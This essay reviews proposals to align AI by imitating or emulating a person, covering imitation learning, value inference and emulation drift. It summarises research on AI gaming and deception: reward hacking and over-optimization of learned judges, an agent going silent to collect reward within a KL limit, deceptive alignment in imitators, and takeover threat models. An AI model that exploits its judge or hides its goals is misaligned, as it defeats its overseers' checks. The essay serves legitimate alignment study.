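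The difficulty shows up in experiments. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods that learn from fixed recordings, including behaviour cloning, do worse in new environments than methods that learn by acting. More varied recordings helped more than extra recordings of the same kind. This is mildly encouraging for Wyeth, since engineers can seek out variety, but no recording of Alice's life can show how she acts as a program.

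### The alien actress

The main argument against expecting a simulation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He compares a system that predicts a person, Alice, to an outside mind that knows her well enough to play her on stage. If this actress correctly guesses which mistakes Alice will make, she can perform them without being prone to them herself. Wyeth calls her the "alien actress".

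In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a text that lists a hash followed by its input. A hash function turns text into a short, random-looking string. The writer can quickly compute the hash from the input, but the predictor sees the hash first, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a way to recover the input that is much better than guessing.

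Suppose Alice keeps a list of random passwords, each made of 16 characters drawn from 16 symbols. On every line she writes the hash first and the password after it. Each line takes her only one hash computation, because she chose the password before she started writing. A program that predicts the page has to work out the password from the hash, and trying all 2^64 possibilities at a billion guesses a second would take about 585 years. A program that can't reverse the hash does best by giving every symbol the same probability, for a log loss of 16 × ln 16, or about 44, on each password. A program that could reverse it would have a loss near zero. So the training score rewards the ability to reverse hashes, which Alice doesn't have and didn't need to write the list.

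Ordinary writing contains milder cases. A news story reports events nobody could have foreseen, and an author may spend days on a paragraph that the program has to predict word by word. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained on such a task ended up thinking the way people do.

Wyeth restates the argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose engineers already had a program that behaves exactly like Alice, including her random variation. One run produces one plausible reply, but log loss depends on the probability of the reply she actually gave. If that probability was one in a thousand, estimating it to within roughly 10% takes about 100,000 runs. Predicting her twentieth word from the previous nineteen takes even more, because the simplest method discards every run that doesn't begin with those nineteen words. If each word had a one in ten chance, only about one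 run in 10^19 would be usable.

Training therefore favours any way of getting the probabilities with less computation. That might be a capable reasoner that draws conclusions about Alice without simulating her. Wyeth accepts this argument. He thinks it is unclear whether such a reasoner would form long-term goals of its own, but he agrees that engineers could not count on it to generalize as Alice does.

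Critics of Yudkowsky's essay replied that the score a perfect predictor would get reveals little about what a real network learns. No network will learn to reverse hashes, so it will assign equal probabilities to the possible answers. Trying to predict Alice's random slips would be similarly wasteful, but the most efficient way to predict her systematic mistakes may be to go through the steps that lead her to them. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people are predictors too, at the level where a brain constantly predicts its next sensations. Calling a network a predictor therefore leaves open how it thinks, as it does for a person.

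Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the narrower claim that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He seems right about this, but it leaves open whether a network that predicts Alice fairly well would do so by copying her steps or by reasoning about her from outside. Researchers would have to examine trained networks to find out.

### When prediction costs no more than acting

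Wyeth also sees a possible solution in this argument. If an agent is deterministic, meaning that its situation fixes its action, a single run of a simulation gives the action, which has probability 1. Sampling and predicting then take the same amount of computation, and the actress loses her advantage over the simulation. He suggests that once training gets close to perfect prediction, it might favour a simulation.

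Determinism helps only if the program has access to whatever determines the action, as the password list shows. Once Alice has chosen a password, nothing about the line is random. The program has trouble only because it lacks the password. Given the password in advance, it could predict the whole line with one hash computation. Similarly, a program that has Alice's letters and bank balance has no information that she slept badly or is still angry with her sister, so her decisions look partly random from the data it has.

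Wyeth's remedy, which he calls "biometric feature conditioning", is to give the program detailed recordings of her brain activity and other measurements of her body along with each letter. These recordings serve the same purpose as the password. They might not remove all the randomness, because no scanner records everything and chance events inside a brain may affect a decision. But they would make her decisions much easier to predict, and so reduce the reward for being cleverer than she is.

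### Copying a sign of the decision

Too much brain data creates another problem. If the recording continues until Alice's hand moves towards the "pay" button, it includes the signals that move her hand. The program can then predict every payment from those signals without learning why she pays. Wyeth describes this as checking whether the person has just chosen instead of predicting what she will choose.

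Imitation can fail in new situations because of causal confusion, in which the imitator responds to something that accompanies an action instead of its cause. Suppose Alice always puts on her reading glasses after deciding to pay a bill. A program that watches her through a camera may learn to pay bills when the glasses are on. It predicts her recorded payments almost perfectly. But when it runs her affairs by itself, Alice no longer puts on her glasses to pay bills, so it never pays one.

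De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), using the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that can see the light may learn to brake when the light is on. In experiments with simulated control tasks and Atari games, they added the expert's previous action to what the learner could see, printing it on the screen in the games. Learners with this extra information tended to perform worse than those without it.

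Ordinary testing misses this. Suppose a recording of Alice's driving contains 10,000 snapshots, and she starts or stops braking 100 times. A program that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at those 100 changes, so it is right 99% of the time. A program that bases its actions on the road but makes a few mistakes might be right 97% of the time. Engineers who test both on snapshots held back from training will choose the first program, even though it will never brake if it starts with the brake off.

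*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces such failures to the same feedback that makes a copy's errors compound. Researchers noticed the problem in a driving system in 1989, and it keeps recurring in self-driving cars. Recordings alone may not be enough to separate the glasses from the decision, but De Haan and colleagues found that a learner could identify the true causes by acting and observing the results, or by asking the expert some questions.

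### Making the brain data older

Wyeth proposes making the problem harder as training goes on by giving the program increasingly outdated brain data. At first the recording might end half a second before Alice acts, then a minute before, and eventually a day before. A recording from yesterday doesn't contain today's hand movement, so to predict the payment, the program has to work out how yesterday's Alice would come to a decision if she saw today's letter.

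This also prepares the program for use, when it won't have a live feed from Alice's brain and will have to keep track of its own version of her state of mind from moment to moment.

But the older the data, the less they determine what Alice does. Over a day, small chance events in her brain add up, and much of what she does depends on what has happened since the recording. Her decisions start to look random again, which gives the actress back some of her advantage. Wyeth has to rely on the untested hope that by then the network already contains a simulation of Alice, and that improving it is easier than replacing it.

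His own caveat, that the program must see everything outside Alice that affects her, becomes more demanding at this stage. Let a be her action, f the data the program receives and w everything else in the world. He needs f to "screen off" the world, which means that

P(a | f, w) = P(a | f)

Someone who also knew w could then predict Alice no better than the program does. This is nearly true if the recording is half a second old. If it is from yesterday, f must also include everything that has reached her senses since, such as the phone call from her sister. If the engineers leave out the call, the program can improve its score by predicting when her sister will phone and what she will say. That takes knowledge of the world and skill in reasoning about it, which an actress would have but a simulation of Alice would not.

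*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks in which the expert knows more than the learner, but the learner can recover the missing information as it observes more. Behaviour cloning can do badly in these tasks even when a policy exists that would eventually match the expert, because it ignores how the learner's poor early decisions change what the learner sees. A copy that starts with yesterday's picture of Alice's mind could make similarly poor early decisions.

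Training from scratch, which Wyeth prefers to adapting a foundation model, is also a precaution in case these remedies don't quite work. He thinks engineers would then get several attempts, as long as the copy doesn't remain capable far beyond the situations where it resembles her. He hopes to give the method a firmer theoretical basis using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of what learning systems with many parameters converge on, but he doesn't think the method has to be fully rigorous.

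### Evidence from mice

The nearest evidence for Wyeth's remedy comes from models trained on recordings of animal brains. Researchers also call these models digital twins. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (*Nature*, 2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. They trained a network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and from measurements of the mouse's behaviour, such as running. The network also predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli, including moving dots and noise patterns. After training on several mice, it could adapt to a new one with little additional data.

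This is good news for Wyeth, because a model that learned from one kind of input predicted a real brain's responses to others, without anyone building the rules of vision into it. The conditions were also close to what he asks for. The researchers knew exactly what was on the screen, so the network didn't have to infer what was happening in the outside world.

The task was much easier than copying Alice, though. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to what the animal has just seen, while her decision about the house depends on years of memories and many parts of her brain. The network predicted brain activity and made no decisions, so its mistakes couldn't change what it saw next. It also adapted quickly to a new mouse because it had already learned from others. Wyeth would have to give up that head start or find a version he considers safe, such as a model that learns only from the brains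 of ordinary people. Moving dots were new to a network that learned from natural videos, but waking up inside a computer would be a much bigger change for a copy of Alice.

### Learning as Alice would learn

Over forty years, Alice would learn from many situations that were unfamiliar at first, so a faithful copy of her has to learn from them too. Another critic of Wyeth's plan doubts that imitation can produce this learning. The critic uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. If engineers trained a network on snapshots of AlphaZero as it improved from a beginner to a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, the critic asks whether the network could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human player, without further training.

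The critic is sure it could not, and sees a person's slow progress from confusion to expertise as the same kind of process. On this view, current language models can capture what people work out over seconds but not what they work out over months. Wyeth at first agreed about AlphaZero, but after the critic explained that the question included future methods, he said such a network could succeed if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

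Engineers could add a separate learning system to the copy, but then imitation would no longer explain why the copy is safe. The critic imagines a Pac-Man player that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts and then trains on the score, and says it would soon stop being kind. Wyeth instead wants a better imitator that copies how a person learns as well as what she does, though he admits that nobody has this yet. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* leaves this part of his plan the most open, since it calls for a theory of how a network can learn to be a learner.

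Wyeth's fallback is that unaligned AI is less of a threat if systems never learn to generalize to unfamiliar situations, and that if they do learn, he sees no reason why imitation learning should lag far behind. The critic also disputes this, replying that imitation could be the only method that fails to generalize. Alice's copy would then be competing with systems that cope with new situations because they were trained in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. The reply seems logically correct, because a copy that becomes incompetent when it stops resembling Alice may do less harm itself but doesn't make anyone else's AI less capable.

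### Would an unfaithful copy be dangerous?

Cohen and Hutter are optimistic about imitation learning because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. Anyone could therefore tell an imitator that took over and caused extinction from a person. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so an advanced imitator will probably not behave this way. They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator from inside.

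One objection is that the imitator could develop goals of its own. Good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and those decisions serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easier to reach with control over the world's resources, so the subroutine that directs attention may try to gain that control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this subroutine has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation it belongs to. It can explain all its observations without assuming that its choices affect the outside world, and that assumption would add a link its observations don't support. Predicting people requires a great deal of information about the Earth, but that information isn't evidence that the subroutine can act there.

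Another objection is that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "do this as Alice would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and pursue it by any means. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all its data, and nobody's behaviour looks like optimal planning. Even spending hours on the wording of a letter is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure the wording is right.

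They also consider deceptive alignment, in which a subroutine imitates Alice only to protect its own aims. They argue that the subroutine's only useful contribution during training would be to approve the output of whatever part computes what Alice would do. Something much simpler could do that, so training should gradually replace the subroutine with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

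These replies make a takeover by an imitator look less likely than its critics claim, but they give less support to the idea that Alice's copy stays faithful to her. Training makes the copy hard to distinguish from her in the situations her records cover, and we have to assume that this continues in other situations. The assumption is fairly safe for extinction, because the copy would have to depart enormously from human behaviour to cause it, but a much smaller departure could lead the copy to sell the house to the wrong buyer. Wyeth is less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter even about safety, and suspects that imitation learning with very large networks is not safe by default.

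### What an imitator fails to rule out

Wyeth also mentions a follow-up by Cohen and others that is more pessimistic about generalization, probably *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). That paper examines a common way of making AI systems, in which developers train an imitator, then train the system to earn rewards while keeping it close to the imitator.

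KL divergence measures how close an imitation is to the person. KL(π‖β) is the average amount of evidence that an action chosen by π gives that π, rather than β, chose it. The order matters. Suppose Alice would never sell the house, but her copy would sell it with probability 0.001. KL(Alice‖copy) is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, so by this measure the copy is excellent. KL(copy‖Alice) is infinite, because a single sale proves that Alice didn't make the decision. Training with log loss keeps the first number small but doesn't limit the second.

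The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, that predicts Alice with the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. Let U be any goal, such as the sum of future rewards, and let E be an event that has never happened before. There is a constant d such that, when E first occurs, for any value v below the best that anyone could achieve on U, some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

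KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

K is again description length, and ξ inside the last bracket is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of code for searching through possible plans. The right-hand side does not depend on how well Alice behaves. If the goal and the event are simple, an agent can pursue that goal almost perfectly and still count as close to her imitator.

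Any program that predicts Alice can be changed so that it behaves as before until her bank fails for the first time, and then does whatever maximizes U. If the change adds 20 bits, the new program starts with about a millionth of the old one's weight. The two make identical predictions until her bank fails, so no amount of data from before then can reduce the new program's weight relative to the old one's. The imitator therefore can't rule out that Alice would do whatever maximizes U after a bank failure.

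If the engineers just let the imitator act, this hardly matters, because it would follow that program about once in a million times. But an agent trained for reward can look for that program and choose it. It incurs the 20-bit penalty once and can then pursue U indefinitely. The theorem therefore shows what could happen if engineers later trained the copy to be a better investor and relied on its resemblance to Alice to keep it in check. It does not show that a pure imitation of Alice is dangerous.

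More data helps very little. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their example is self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another experiment tested for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with an empty reply counting as neutral. It could depart from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. With the 20-nat limit, the agent used most of the permitted departure early on to switch to saying nothing, then repeatedly collected the neutral reward. Another language model compared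 the conversations and preferred the original teacher 89% of the time. With the 10-nat limit, the agent was less completely silent, but the original was still preferred 85% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 behaves this way. The original model gave silence a higher probability than its training data justified. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn the reward.

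The proposed repair is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of Alice and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.3 to Alice selling the house and 0.7 to her keeping it, while another assigns probability 1 to her keeping it. The imitator sells with probability 0, keeps with probability 0.7, and asks Alice the remaining 0.3 of the time. If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than Alice does. An agent that stays close to this imitator therefore stays at least as close to Alice.

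Alice would have to answer fewer questions over time. According to an earlier theorem, if p_t is the probability that the imitator asks at decision t, the sum of p_t³ over all time is finite. This allows p_t to fall quite slowly. If it fell as 1/√t, she would get a little over 400 questions in forty years at three decisions a day, which sounds bearable. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, or even how to approximate it well enough to test. It would also ask most often when something new happened to her, such as a stroke, which might leave her unable to reply.

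## What can be done with a model of a person?

Suppose the engineers build a program that responds to every situation exactly as Alice would. They could extract her values from it and give them to a better planner, use it to evaluate plans that another system proposes, or let it act for her. Each use has problems that a more accurate copy would not solve.

### Extracting her values

An AI that does only what Alice would do repeats her mistakes. To do better, it has to know which of her actions are mistakes. Christiano calls a simplified version of this task the "easy goal inference problem". In this version, the AI has unlimited computing power and knows what Alice would do in every possible situation, and it has to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He considered even this problem unsolved.

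*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why it is so hard to infer a person's values from her behavior. It describes a person using two components. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner p, which contains all her good sense and biases, turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. An accurate model of her already gives the AI all of π, so watching her for longer adds nothing.

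Suppose Alice visits her brother when he is ill and stays at home when he is well:

| Situation | Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother ill | Visit | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Brother ill | Stay at home | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brother well | Visit | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Brother well | Stay at home | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A rational Alice with reward R picks the option with the higher reward in each situation, so she visits her brother when he is ill and stays at home when he is well. An anti-rational Alice with reward −R always picks the option with the lower reward, so she does the same. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if the pair (p, R) fits Alice's behaviour π, the pair (−p, −R) does too. But an AI that gave −R to a competent planner would keep Alice away from her brother whenever he was ill.

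Other pairs fit her just as well. Perhaps Alice wants exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for everything else. She then never makes a mistake, and an AI with this reward function would leave her pension letters unopened. Or perhaps she wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward. Such a planner fits every reward function, so her behaviour alone can't rule any of them out. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

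Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when too many fit, doesn't help here. Running p on R gives π for any fitting pair, so no fitting pair can have a much shorter description than π itself. Given π, the two strange pairs in the last paragraph take only a few extra lines of code, so their descriptions are close to the minimum length. Reversing a pair lengthens its description by only two minus signs.

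A pair that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are errors and how large the errors are. The planner would have to include, for example, that people offer more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and they change their minds about their own values depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, but the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

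Smaller ambiguities remain even if Alice is rational. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the behaviour of an ideal expert determines her reward only up to a "potential", which is like a bonus she gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. Adding a potential doesn't affect her choices, but it could mislead an AI that later acts in a world with different rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that, in a standard model of noisy choice, any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen can be explained by some reward function. That reward need not be the person's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in beliefs. If Alice avoids a bridge, she may think it is unsafe, or she may prefer the other road.

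### How people understand each other

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation alone. An AI would need some too. One reader of Armstrong's shorter account of the result thought that people can work out only what others like them want, and would find a random stranger mostly puzzling.

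Another reader thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. He argued that using a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, instead of stabbing himself, counted against the theory that he is anti-rational and wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function is easy, but that a huge number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Even the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want can mislead an AI. If people are unknowingly making a disaster more likely, the AI could conclude that they want the disaster.

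How many assumptions Alice needs depends on what the AI can do. The reward functions that pass a few common-sense tests probably give similar results for sandwiches and gas bills, but they may differ on choices she has never had to make. A powerful planner would face many such choices.

Some researchers build assumptions about people's rationality into the model. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that infers a task from a few demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator plans sensibly but imperfectly. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, which lets an AI infer some values from others. If Alice wants her brother to walk again and believes that physiotherapy will help, she presumably wants him to have physiotherapy, even if nobody has seen her arrange it. This would help an AI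 infer values that her behaviour never reveals, as long as her values do have that structure.

### Modelling what she believed when she approved

Alice may approve of something because she has misunderstood it. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator thought had happened. If the AI knows that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, it can treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping, but not as evidence that she values hands being in front of balls.

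They assume she thinks in terms of features. Let λ list how strongly each feature is present in the outcome, ε how strongly she believes it is present, and r how much she likes it. The real value of the outcome is λ · r, the sum of each feature's strength times how much she likes it. Her feedback is ε · r. An AI that knows ε and her feedback can try to solve for r.

In one of their examples, a child scores four stories:

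| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting story B twice from story D leaves one unit of non-linear telling and a score of 2, so non-linear telling is worth 2. It then follows from story B that moral lessons are worth −1, which makes scariness worth 1 and rule-breaking −2. Four scores are enough to predict what the child would think of any other story with these features.

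The method fails if the scores never depend on some feature. Suppose a reviewer rates several programs, only one of which has a security flaw, and she overlooks it. Her scores then contain no information about how she values flaws, and the AI could conclude that she likes them. If she also rates a program with a flaw she notices, the AI can learn how she values flaws, as long as it knows that she overlooked the first one. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever the evaluator's beliefs about the examples cover, in this additive sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

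An accurate copy of Alice would be useful because engineers could ask it what it thinks happened as well as whether it approves. They would still have to decide which features she thinks in. Lang and Forré show that an inexact model of her beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and they tentatively suggest building one from a large language model. But their method relies on the normative assumption that her scores reflect what she likes, which would be wrong if she scored a story highly to be polite.

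### Using the copy as a judge

Engineers can avoid having to separate Alice's wants from her mistakes by asking the copy which plans it likes. The danger is that an AI searching for plans the copy likes may select a future that looks attractive but turns out to be terrible, which Armstrong calls a "siren world". Alice rarely meets such plans in ordinary life because nobody is searching for them.

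Suppose 999 plans in every 1,000 are honest. The copy scores them at their real value, which is spread evenly from 0 to 99. The remaining plan hides a disaster. The copy gives it 100, but it is really worth −100. A planner generates some number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score:

| Plans generated | Winner's average score | Winner's average real value |
|---|---|---|
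| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 10 | 90 | 88 |
| 100 | 98 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 100 | −27 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −100 |

The copy is accurate throughout, since Alice would be fooled by the same plans. Generating ten plans helps her a lot, but generating 10,000 makes disaster almost certain, even as the scores keep improving. A planner that deliberately searched for high scores would find a disastrous plan sooner than one that generated plans at random.

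### Over-optimization in practice

Developers of language models already use learned judges, called reward models. They train a reward model on people's choices of the better answer in each pair, then adjust the language model to score well with it. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as this adjustment continues, using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges. The quality of the answers, as scored by the fixed model, rose at first, roughly with the square root of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and then levelled off or fell.

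Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the permitted departure from the original model, measured as KL divergence. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

They tested the part of the formula that involves M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the person, and much smaller models were trained to imitate it on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each new prompt, a small model chose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large model's score for that answer served as its true quality. For the smallest model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so it is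 more certain that the peak gain grows slowly with M than that it follows a particular curve.

Under the bare formula, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so someone who has made 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion, which is more than Alice can make. For a planner that picks the best of N options, K is close to log N, so the theoretical limit stops rising once N is about as large as M. If she has compared 500 pairs of plans, searching through millions of plans would gain her little and may find a siren.

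The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, so it measures only how far a small judge falls short of a large one. A perfect copy of Alice would remove that error, but it would still approve of some things that are not good for her, and the experiment does not measure how often that happens.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with a score that rewarded features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 evaluations, the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but a measure of correctness stayed near zero. The researchers chose that score because it was superficial, so the experiment shows how a bad judge fails, not how often learned judges are that bad.

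An imperfect judge doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same number to every score. It still ranks the options correctly, so optimizing its scores does no harm. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favour the options that a search would find. Engineers can collect new comparisons and retrain the judge as the system learns to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimization, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before. The survey also reports similar over-optimization in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

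Turner objects to the whole arrangement. If an agent aims to get high evaluations of its plans, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and it gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. The designers therefore need an evaluator that can withstand an agent they built themselves. In contrast, someone who loves her brother uses her judgement to choose among a few ways to help him, and she would be horrified to find that she had chosen one because it exploited a weakness in that judgement.

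Turner would rather have agents care about the brother himself than about anyone's judgment of how he is doing. The table of plans supports this view when the search is wide, but much less when a planner offers Alice ten options. His alternative also requires engineers to instil the right motives, which Wyeth hoped to avoid by copying a person who already has them.

### A judge who can consult copies of herself

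Another response is to give the judge more help, as in Christiano's proposal HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Alice receives a question and can ask further questions of a machine that answers exactly as she would. The Alice inside the machine can consult the same kind of machine, and so on without limit.

Suppose Alice has to judge a 200-page plan for her estate. She gives 20 pages to each of ten copies of herself, and each copy gives two pages to each of ten more. This takes 111 Alices, and none of them reads more than two pages of the plan and ten short reports. One copy reads the ruinous clause on page 143, which a two-page summary would omit.

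Engineers can't run an unlimited hierarchy, so they would approximate it by "iterated amplification". Alice would answer questions with the help of a model, and the engineers would train a new model to give the same answers. She would then consult the new model, and the process would repeat. Researchers call the general idea amplification because a group can examine more than one person could.

Christiano regarded HCH as his best exact definition of a person's enlightened judgement, but he thought it had problems. He didn't know whether such a system could be as capable as the prediction algorithm behind it. He also expected a conflict between capability and safety, because a more guarded Alice would be more likely to protect her interests but would get less done.

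The 111 Alices are also copies of the same person. If a well-written paragraph would mislead one of them, it would mislead any other who read it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of 111 strangers. The danger might also come from a clause on page 12 combined with one on page 143, and the copies who read those pages could each report that everything is fine.

Armstrong has suggested that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that every terrible plan has an objection that someone could state and the person would accept. If this is true, Alice needs a process that finds these objections, such as a debate in which one AI attacks another's proposal. Nobody has proved Armstrong's suggestion, and one sceptic thought that people might recognize something important about a future only after long reflection, without any argument that such a process could check.

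### Letting the copy act

A copy that acts doesn't need anyone to extract its values, and it chooses from the few plans that occur to it. Wyeth makes four claims about such copies, which he calls weak and strong "upload sufficiency" and "upload necessity":

| Thesis | Claim | Wyeth's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident that it is true |
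| Strong sufficiency | An emulation can serve its original almost perfectly | Roughly true of some people |
| Weak necessity | In practice, it is very hard to make a smarter agent that shares a person's values without building it around an emulation of her | Believes it, at least for himself |
| Strong necessity | Only an emulation can be a perfectly aligned successor | Plausible, perhaps for nearly everyone |

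Wyeth's argument for sufficiency starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans his brain and runs a copy at high speed. The copy would still want to protect his family, prevent global catastrophes and find out whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. Wyeth doesn't think the copy would plot against him, and he half-seriously practises for this by not squashing bugs. He accepts that some treatment would break the bond between them, such as torturing the copy or running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane.

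Wyeth's argument for necessity depends on his belief that evaluating a person's values exactly more or less requires running her mind. He expects that even a robot that starts out ignorant of her goals, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, would eventually contain an emulation of her if it succeeded. He also thinks people's values naturally refer to the people who hold them. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and it would not be enough for him if somebody else solved them.

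Wyeth considers several counterexamples to necessity:

- Selfless altruists might serve one another's values as well as their own copies would. He concedes that this may be a real exception, though he suspects that each of them would build a slightly different ideal world.
- Parents care about their children without being copies of them. He answers that parents achieve part of this by shaping what the children value, and that they also have very detailed mental models of them.
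- Close friends care about each other too, but he thinks a friendship is close to the extent that each friend can simulate the other, which supports his view.
- A superintelligent AI in a sealed computer could produce mathematical proofs for people to check by machine. He accepts this in principle, but the AI could withhold proofs selectively to mislead its users, or attack the checking program.

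The examples of parents and friends seem to weaken the practical claim more than he allows. A good nurse or accountant helps people a great deal with only a rough idea of what goes on in their minds. An AI comparing two plans can also ignore whatever is the same under both, as Alice could ignore the stranger in Mumbai, so it doesn't need to know her opinion of poetry to predict which of two boilers she would prefer. Emulation may be necessary for perfect alignment, but she needs far less than perfect alignment from an AI that manages her affairs.

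### Drift

Even a perfect copy starts to have its own experiences as soon as it runs. At 100 times human speed, it lives nearly two years in a week, and 4,000 years in the 40 that Alice wants it to serve. One reader of Wyeth's plan pointed out that his own values already differ from those he held ten years ago. A fast copy would also find ordinary conversation painfully slow, which might change it in ways that no human life would.

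Wyeth answers that people usually endorse the changes in their values, and that adult minds are fairly stable. He feels protective of the person he was ten or fifteen years ago and can't imagine wanting him dead. The reader suspected that most of this endorsement is close to a tautology, because the people who approve of the new values are the ones who now have them. A fairer test would be to ask Alice at forty whether she approves of the values her copy will have after a thousand years, and the reader could easily imagine being horrified by them.

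Wyeth expects a one-time copy to drift unless someone takes precautions. The copy would have to keep studying the original person to understand her current goals, and he suspects that strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, or sometimes into something worse. He also suggests much shorter runs, in which a person runs an emulation for twenty seconds to see whether it was about to regret a line of thought, so that she can avoid the mistake herself. Short runs leave little time for drift, but they are too short for tasks such as looking after a house.

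### Copies of other people

An accurate emulation of a cruel person would also be cruel. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that people often confuse having human values with caring about other humans, although Stalin had plenty of human desires. Even a decent person might become a tyrant if given superhuman powers of persuasion. Emulations could also improve themselves and compete, and someone who raised her IQ to 1,000 would still be at the mercy of a rival with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. On this view, society needs a trustworthy AI to police emulations before it can safely create any, so it can't rely on emulation to produce that AI.

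Wyeth's plan is to emulate more than ten people after thorough testing, and perhaps eventually the whole population. If some emulations proved to be evil, the others could join forces against them and hold them to common rules, as people do today. This is plausible while the emulations have similar abilities, but much less so if one becomes far more capable than the rest. A reader of *3. Uploading* suggested studying and editing an emulation in a laboratory until it was safe. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving something like a person, and would accept it only if humanity were in desperate trouble.

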